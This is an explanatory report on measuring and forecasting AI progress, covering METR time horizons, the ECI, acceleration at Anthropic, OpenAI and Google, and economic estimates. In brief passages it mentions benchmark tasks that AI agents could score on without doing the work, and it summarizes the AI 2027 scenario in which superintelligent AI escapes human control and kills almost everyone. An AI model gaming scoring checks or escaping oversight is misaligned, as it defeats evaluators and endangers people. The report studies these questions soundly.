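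The ECI's zero point and unit size are conventions, as with IQ. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that GPT-5 scored 150. A score of 165 does not mean that a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a tradeoff, since the ECI can combine many benchmarks but its units are harder to interpret than hours.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

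The same progress can appear as a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and as an exponential on METR's. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, close to METR's own figure of 131. This is not independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

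### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the agent fails about half the time. Once the agent passes most of the longest tasks, the results show that its horizon is not short but put almost no upper limit on it.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 30 hours, there are ten of them, and an agent passes eight. With *β* at 0.6, as in the earlier example, its 50% horizon would be about 150 hours. If it passes one more, the estimate jumps to about 380 hours. (A real estimate also uses the shorter tasks, which steadies it somewhat.)

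Benchmark saturation was already happening in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is close to the previous version's horizon, and the top is more than a working week. Cotra, who works at METR, called the benchmark "nearly saturated" and did not take the exact number literally. A saturated benchmark can no longer show whether AI has stopped improving or has mastered the subject.

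The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR usually has about four attempts at each task. At that rate, thirty tasks that each take a working month (167 hours) would need about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work. The wages alone would come to $2 million at $100 an hour. Many attempts would also fail and so provide no completion time. In the largest of the original task sets, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

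METR would also have to write the tasks, check that they are possible, and build a scoring program that an AI can't trick. In its January revision it dropped 15 tasks, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or an AI could easily get the points without doing the work. METR is already short of capacity, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that some new models may not be measured for a while and others may never be.

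Having experts estimate how long a task would take is far cheaper than measuring it, but the estimates are less reliable for the very tasks needed to test the newest models.

### Does capability have a unit?

Some critics object that even a perfect test could not show that AI capability is growing exponentially, because capability has no unit. Benchmark scores can rank models, but they can't show how far apart the models are. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that benchmark scores have equal intervals like this. A rise from 40% to 50% might need a small improvement in the model and a rise from 50% to 60% a much larger one, depending on how many tasks of each difficulty the designer included.

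The ECI has this problem too. Its intervals depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Designers also keep writing new benchmarks to separate current models. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, or favor the skills that companies have been training, part of a rise in the index may come from the change in tests.

Hours seem to solve the problem because two hours are twice as long as one, but critics reply that hours measure the tasks, and that the relationship between task length and capability may be far from linear. If each additional level of difficulty doubles the time people need, an AI that advances one level every four months will double its time horizon every four months. Its time horizon grows exponentially, even though it gains levels at a steady rate, because human working time grows exponentially with difficulty.

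Cotra's figures show why it would be odd to treat capability as proportional to hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. By that measure, the seven-hour gain would be a bigger advance than everything AI research had achieved up to Opus 4.5.

Nguyen and Fithian tested part of this using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models passed it, without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Each doubling added about the same difficulty over most of the range, but almost none between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 3 minutes and 25 minutes were about equally hard for AI. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart.

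Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a METR-style model did, by all 12 measures they used. The improvement was concentrated among models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them to hours. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart on its usual logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space. So the long upward trend does not depend on measuring in hours. In their model, each one-unit gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on every task in METR's suite by the same factor. But this applies only to that suite. They assume, rather than show, that its tasks represent software work, and longer tasks may not continue the straight part of the line.

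The best reply to the critics is to stop looking for a unit of general capability and make claims about hours instead. "The longest software task that AI completes half the time doubles every four months" is true or false whatever intelligence turns out to be. The claim also matters to businesses, which pay for work by the hour. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes many of the critics' objections to ordinary scores but objects less to METR's horizons, because they estimate a real-world quantity directly.

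The objection does rule out the common inference that AI has become twice as capable because its time horizon has doubled. It also weakens claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, because a change in the trend may come from the mix of tests. Forecasts can still be stated in hours, but they have to specify who is being timed. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming tasks to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The same task could therefore count as a one-hour task or a ten-hour task, depending on who does it.

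### What OpenAI found in its own research

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published estimates of how often AI agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. The tasks come from ordinary work, so they are less artificial than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours.

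The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents still had trouble with planning experiments and research judgment, and work that looked finished sometimes needed a lot of correction. That fits METR's results on judgment.

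METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour ranges are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, respectively. A logistic curve through those two points gives the lengths in the last two rows.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
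| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at which the curve gives 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length at which the curve gives 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend on its benchmark, but the length at 80% success hardly changed. The 80% figures are much less certain because they lie far below the two-hour tasks where the curve starts. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% length would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% length would have changed by only a few minutes.

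The two lengths might plausibly diverge because task length had become less important to whether an agent succeeded, as the October curve is flatter than the March one. If an agent is good at watching a training run and bad at writing serving code, giving it a shorter piece of serving code may not help much. The average success rate can then stay below 80% even on quite short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which similarly found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI's success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

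OpenAI's figures have weaknesses that METR's don't. OpenAI sells the agents and also estimates both the human hours and the success rates. Researchers may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which jobs to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

### Naam's thirtyfold gap

Naam argues, based on real work inside AI companies, that the famous charts are badly misleading. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's research tasks and about nine minutes for Google's. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, which covers only a single period. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of nearly nine hours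 and about six hours.

He raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, since neither is a fair test of the AI. Without the adjustment, the gap would be wider. The curve in the table also reaches 16 minutes, but from unadjusted figures, which suggests that agents do somewhat worse on short tasks than that simple curve predicts.

The benchmark side of Naam's comparison also assumes that the five-point rule still works at scores higher than those it came from. He uses the rule to convert ECI scores to hours because METR's published measurements lag behind the newest models. The longest 80% horizon that METR had measured when LEAP's spring survey closed was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Models improved between spring and October, so 12 is probably too low, but some of the difference between 12 and 33 depends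 on that assumption.

Much of the gap may also come from whose hours are counted. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while a company may judge a task by how long its own specialist would need. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about three. The factor of 5 to 18 that Kwa and colleagues found on METR's own code would reduce it to between two and seven. However, that range comes from a small set of tasks at one organization, and OpenAI's hours may not be specialists' hours.

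The remainder probably reflects how messy real work is. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but as of 2025 they had improved at a similar pace on both.

If growth is exponential, a fixed handicap soon stops mattering. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which takes less than two years at METR's rate. Naam anticipates this reply and argues that the gap is widening, because at 80% success OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

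The curves fitted to OpenAI's figures partly support him. From March to October, a horizon that doubled every 131 days would have roughly tripled. OpenAI's 80% length rose by about 30%, so that gap more than doubled. The 50% length rose by a factor of about 2.6, so the gap at that level barely widened. (At 50% the gap is also smaller, perhaps twentyfold, if benchmark horizons are still five times longer at 50% than at 80%.)

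Few people have replied to Naam. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR and the ECI as evidence that powerful AI is close. Hanania prefers market indicators to such extrapolations. But Naam's evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean AI will complete four out of five nine-hour jobs a company gives it.

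The success rate that matters depends on how hard failures are to spot and undo. If a researcher can check an agent's result in a few minutes, handing over a two-hour task may save a lot of time even with a 50% chance of success, and OpenAI's figures show that such tasks are getting longer quickly. If a mistake is hard to spot or undo, even an 80% success rate may be far too low, and by that standard seven months of rapid progress on benchmarks changed much less.

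## What patterns of growth do forecasts for the next five to ten years assume?

How much a thirtyfold gap between benchmarks and real work will matter in 2031 depends on how AI's abilities grow in the meantime. Forecasters mostly assume that growth will stay at a constant rate, speed up, slow down or level off. These patterns can agree closely about next year and still disagree enormously about 2031. To compare them, suppose that the best AI at the end of 2026 has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, so that it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. (The 16 hours are only an illustration.)

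### Steady exponential growth

If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Kwa and colleagues assumed this pattern in 2025, when they extended METR's seven-month doubling time and predicted that within five years AI could do many software tasks that take people a month. The table starts from 16 hours and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

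| Doubling time | Growth in five years | Horizon at the end of 2031 | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32-fold | 512 hours | 3 months |
| 7 months | About 380-fold | About 6,100 hours | 3 years |
| 3.6 months | About 104,000-fold | About 1.7 million hours | 830 years |

The doubling time in the last row, about 110 days, is within METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Over five years, doubling every 161 days leads to a horizon of 21 working years, while doubling every 107 days leads to about 1,100. An uncertainty of about 20% in the doubling time therefore produces a fiftyfold uncertainty in the forecast.

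Forecast time horizons eventually stop being meaningful, because a person works about 80,000 hours in a 40-year career and METR could never time anyone on a longer task. A 16-hour horizon passes 80,000 hours after a little more than 12 doublings, which take 44 months at the fastest rate in the table and about seven years at the middle one. Only team projects are longer, and a job that takes 100 people eight years differs in kind from one that would take one person 800 years. The practical limit comes much sooner, because timing people on tasks that last even a few months would be too expensive.

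The usual explanation for steady exponential growth is that AI companies keep multiplying their inputs. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which cites Epoch AI, the combined computing power of all AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. Customers pay for part of this. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in the part of 2026 he covers.

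Companies have also found better ways to use their chips. They train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and argued that loss doesn't reflect the second stage at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, gives his figures for OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (between 0.902 and 0.904), but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

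A trend in capability can stay smooth while its causes change. Companies found a new source of progress when pretraining stalled, which gives some reason to trust the trend. But they could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly at first because they had been spending little on it, and they can't repeat that increase.

### Growth that speeds up

If AI helps improve AI, each advance can make the next one come sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible result called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

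Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *a* less time than the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*d* + *d*(1 − *a*) + *d*(1 − *a*)² + … = *d*(1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ)/*a* months.

As *n* grows, (1 − *a*)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into *d*/*a* months. If the first doubling takes four months and each one is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in April 2030.

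AI will not be completing infinitely long tasks in April 2030. The formula leaves out whatever would stop the acceleration, such as the weeks that a training run takes or the chips that it needs. It must therefore fail some time before *d*/*a* months have passed, but it doesn't show when. The date is also very sensitive to *a*. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the formula reaches infinity after 80 months instead of 40. Yet the first five doublings take 18.1 months instead of 16.4, a difference that METR could easily miss.

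The day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, described below, Ajeya Cotra applied this reasoning to them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) spells out a similar series, in which Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one year, and successive two-year advances might then take six months, three months and six weeks. This is the formula with *d* at 12 months and *a* at one half. The whole series adds up to 24 months, of which 12 have already passed. But METR observed only one speed-up, so the halving at every later step is an assumption.

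Other models of self-improvement predict much slower progress. One by Thomas Kwa, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

World Commerce Review describes the underlying question as a contest between self-improvement and diminishing returns. A simple equation can express it. Let *S* be the quality of AI's software, and let

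growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S*^(*p* − *q*)

where *k* is a constant, *p* measures how strongly better AI speeds up research and *q* measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If *p* is larger than *q*, growth accelerates. If *q* is larger, growth slows even though AI is helping, and if they are equal, growth is exponential. So it isn't enough to show that AI speeds up AI research. The help has to grow faster than the difficulty.

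Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether AI could improve explosively through better software alone, given that research requires both thinking and experiments. If extra thinking can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a middle case in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With no additional chips, ten times the research labor makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor makes it about 13 times as fast. If labor substitutes for compute less easily than this formula assumes, adding labor can speed up progress only to a fixed limit.

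### Growth that slows

If each doubling instead takes a fraction *b* longer than the last, the number of doublings in *t* months is

*n* = ln(1 + *bt*/*d*) / ln(1 + *b*)

If each doubling takes a fixed percentage longer than the one before, growth never stops, but after five years the horizon is much shorter than it would be at a constant rate. A horizon that starts at 16 hours and first doubles in four months would reach about 260 working years at the end of 2031 if the doubling time stayed constant. It would reach about six working years if each doubling took 10% longer, and one working year if each took 25% longer.

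LEAP's experts seem to expect a sharper slowdown than either of these. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and even odds of eight hours by 2030. That implies about 1.2 doublings in three or four years, or one every two and a half to three years. This inference is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. METR's recent doubling time is about four months. Such a slow rate is hard to reconcile with the panel's other predictions unless many of its members expect something to impede progress soon.

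Electricity could be one limit on this growth. AI used about 1% of US electricity in 2024. If AI's computing power in the United States kept doubling every seven months until 2030, it would grow about 1,250-fold in six years. Even if chips did 40% more arithmetic per watt each year, making them 7.5 times as efficient by 2030, AI would need about 166 times as much electricity as in 2024, which is more than the whole country used that year. LEAP's median expert expects AI's share to be 7% in 2030. If chips improve by 40% a year, that allows computing power to double only about every 12 or 13 months. The seven-month doubling almost certainly can't last until 2030, even though companies can build data centers abroad and chips may improve faster than that.

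Money sets a similar limit. If the leading AI companies now take in $100 billion a year between them, revenue that grew eightfold every year would exceed the output of the world economy (roughly $120 trillion) in less than three and a half years. Revenue growth therefore has to slow a great deal before 2031, and spending on chips can't grow faster than revenue indefinitely. Computing power may also become more expensive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that its price could rise tenfold or more in the coming years because AI will create so much demand for it. Patel expects this to last only until robots can build most of the supply chain.

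Limits on ideas and data are harder to quantify. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic progress would prevent further gains over the following 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Its finding also covers only one of the five years in question. The limits on electricity and money take effect later, so a forecaster can reasonably expect very fast progress in 2027 and much slower progress by 2031.

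### A plateau

A logistic curve begins like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, *K*:

*H*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*H*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*d*))

The explanation for this pattern is that a method has a natural limit, and each gain uses up part of what remains. While the horizon is far below the ceiling, the 1 in the denominator has little effect and *K* cancels, leaving the exponential formula *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). Early data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling, however many measurements there are. The table uses a four-month doubling time.

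| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| After one year | 128 | 128 | 115 |
| After two years | 1,024 | 1,014 | 510 |
| After three years | 8,192 | 7,573 | 893 |

After a year, a ceiling of six working months has lowered the horizon by only a tenth. Nobody would notice a difference that small, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a twelvefold range. Even the twofold difference after two years might be hard to see, and by then the horizon has passed half the ceiling, where a logistic curve turns from speeding up to slowing down. A forecaster who waits for clear evidence of the ceiling will get it when rapid growth is mostly over. An observed slowdown could still be the third pattern, in which growth continues forever at a falling rate.

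*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a real example of this problem. It reports how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. A recent model scored about 0.76, or 47%. The score can't reach zero, because nobody could predict every token of a program with certainty, but OpenAI does not know what the lowest possible score is.

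Pachocki expects progress on this measure to slow as models approach the floor, but he also expects each small gain there to bring a larger leap in intelligence. If so, the measure would level off while ability continued to climb, as happens when a benchmark saturates. A plateau in a measure is therefore evidence of a plateau in AI only if the measure still tracks what people care about.

### Which curve fits the past?

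Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means that the time horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to early data, checked how well they predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. A curve scores poorly on this test if it fits past data closely but doesn't predict what follows.

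Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

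A switch from one straight line to a steeper one has very different consequences from hyperbolic growth, but the two were hard to tell apart up to April 2026. The measures that accelerated also mostly cover programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR investigated Anthropic to find out whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. If the new rate held, progress that would have taken five years at the old rate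 would take 30 months at twice that rate, 46 months at 1.3 times and 20 months at three times.

Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but called that number very uncertain and thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025.

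Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others a road map.

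Estimates from the published evidence depend heavily on method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, but he did so by treating Anthropic's Mythos model as a one-time jump that came from a much larger training run, as Rodriguez explains. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That may be true, but readers can't see the rest of the evidence and have to trust METR's judgment about it.

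A more interesting objection, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic's acceleration may have the same cause as OpenAI's a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credits coding agents with the earlier speed-up, because agents in 2024 were too weak. If so, Anthropic's models are now improving at a faster but constant rate, and there is no special reason to expect further acceleration. However, coding agents could also explain the timing, since Claude became able to write code by itself for hours around October 2025.

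Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, set out to cast doubt on METR's doubling and ended up convinced by it, according to Rodriguez. But in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he disputes the cause. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips would explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute, which is separate from the compute researchers use to test ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, when labor and compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that to METR's 80% lowers AI's share to about 44%. Tadepalli also puts it below half. The weak point in his argument is that he infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives and has no record of its purchases. If he is right, the acceleration is real but more expensive to continue, because every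 further step needs more chips as well as better AI.

Evidence on individual researchers is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those answers little weight. A speed-up in one person's tasks doesn't carry over to a whole company, where other work becomes the bottleneck. In July, METR also tested six AI models without human help on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. People achieve each 1% improvement with about $2,500 worth of work. Newer models may do better. The result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people.

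METR also lists reasons why its estimate might be too low. The index barely registered an acceleration in mathematics while AI was beginning to solve some of the field's most famous problems. On balance, a real acceleration at Anthropic on checkable tasks seems likely, by a factor of about 1.4 to 2, but the evidence that it will compound is much weaker.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss bends even more sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. A drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

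Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that ability is growing seven times faster. Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 come from the flat part of the curve, when reinforcement learning was producing large gains that did not show up in loss. That part may also have been unusually flat. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the steep part reflects OpenAI catching up and will end. OpenAI similarly attributes the drop mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power and a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity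 As Measure of Intelligence*. One concern is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the score by itself.

By contrast, Google DeepMind found that AI progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organizational investment. But in a later interview, published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

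The two statements may be compatible if Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI now helps build its successors, which is a much looser use of the term than Anthropic's. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, even one the company measures itself. Google's experience also shows that a company can automate most of its coding without accelerating, perhaps because writing code is not what holds AI research back.

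### AI 2027 as a dated forecast

The best-known forecast of accelerating growth is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each generation of AI agents to build the next. In early 2026 its agents speed up algorithmic progress by 50% compared with people working alone. At the start of 2027 better agents raise the pace to three times that of people alone. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the speed-up to about fourfold. By the autumn its AI researchers make a year's progress every week. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, as Rodriguez recounts, people have lost any real chance of controlling superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, and by 2030 it has killed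 almost everyone.

The scenario is unusually useful to forecasters because it gives a month for each step, and its authors have since checked its predictions. In late 2025 they published a new model in which coding is fully automated a few years later than in their earlier one. In February 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event due in March 2027 would happen about a year late, in early 2028. Naam notes that their more recent updates again project a singularity fairly soon.

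AI progress is ahead of the AI 2027 scenario or behind it, depending on the measure. Rodriguez points out that the twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic doesn't occur in AI 2027 until early 2027, so the world may be a few months ahead of schedule. The comparison is loose, because AI 2027's multipliers describe how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, while METR's describes how much faster the models improve overall, whatever the cause. Naam compares task lengths instead, and finds that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% success are far shorter than the scenario projected.

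Both can be true, because AI might speed up research a great deal while still failing at many of the jobs researchers give it. But AI 2027 depends on AI taking over the work within months, not just speeding it up, and a company where people are still involved in 88% of code changes is a long way from that. The scenario's boldest predictions are all for 2027, so its most important tests are still to come.

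### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

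OpenAI's Pachocki also compares AI research to mathematics. His company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when one model suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing an idea about AI often takes an expensive experiment. Pachocki concedes that his field relies more on experiments, but points out that people in it have repeatedly missed simple insights for years, and an AI might find those without many chips. How far the analogy holds probably depends on how many such insights are left.

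Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Treating these as the same event, which is only approximately right, implies a chance of about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% a year after that until 2040. So Erdil's forecast includes a serious possibility of explosive growth now and, if that doesn't happen, much slower growth afterward.

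Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosion within about two years, so he takes the possibility seriously and disagrees with Patel mainly about how likely it is. The end of 2028 will be a fair test of Patel's claim about AI researchers. If AI can't match the best of them by then, Patel will have been wrong, and the outcome Erdil considered four times as likely as the alternative will have happened. If it can, Erdil's forecast will look poor, but one such miss wouldn't prove him badly calibrated. Nobody will be able to say how wrong or right Patel was, because he attached no probability to his dates.

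## How much could AI change the economy within ten years?

Even if AI matches the best human AI researchers by 2028, as Patel expects, the average American worker might produce only slightly more in 2036 than past trends suggest. Economists' estimates of AI's effect over a decade range from under 1% in total to growth so fast that output doubles every few years. Economists disagree mainly about how much work AI can do, how quickly firms will hand it over, and how much the remaining work will limit growth.

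### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, treats the economy as a long list of tasks. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share of the economy. For AI, this gives

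productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital.

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could do or speed up tasks worth 19.9% of the economy. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with AI writing and customer-service tools suggested that it cuts labor costs by about 27%. Labor accounts for a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying everything together,

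0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. When he allows for harder tasks, the gain falls to about 0.53%.

The table shows what happens with other inputs.

| | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
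|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
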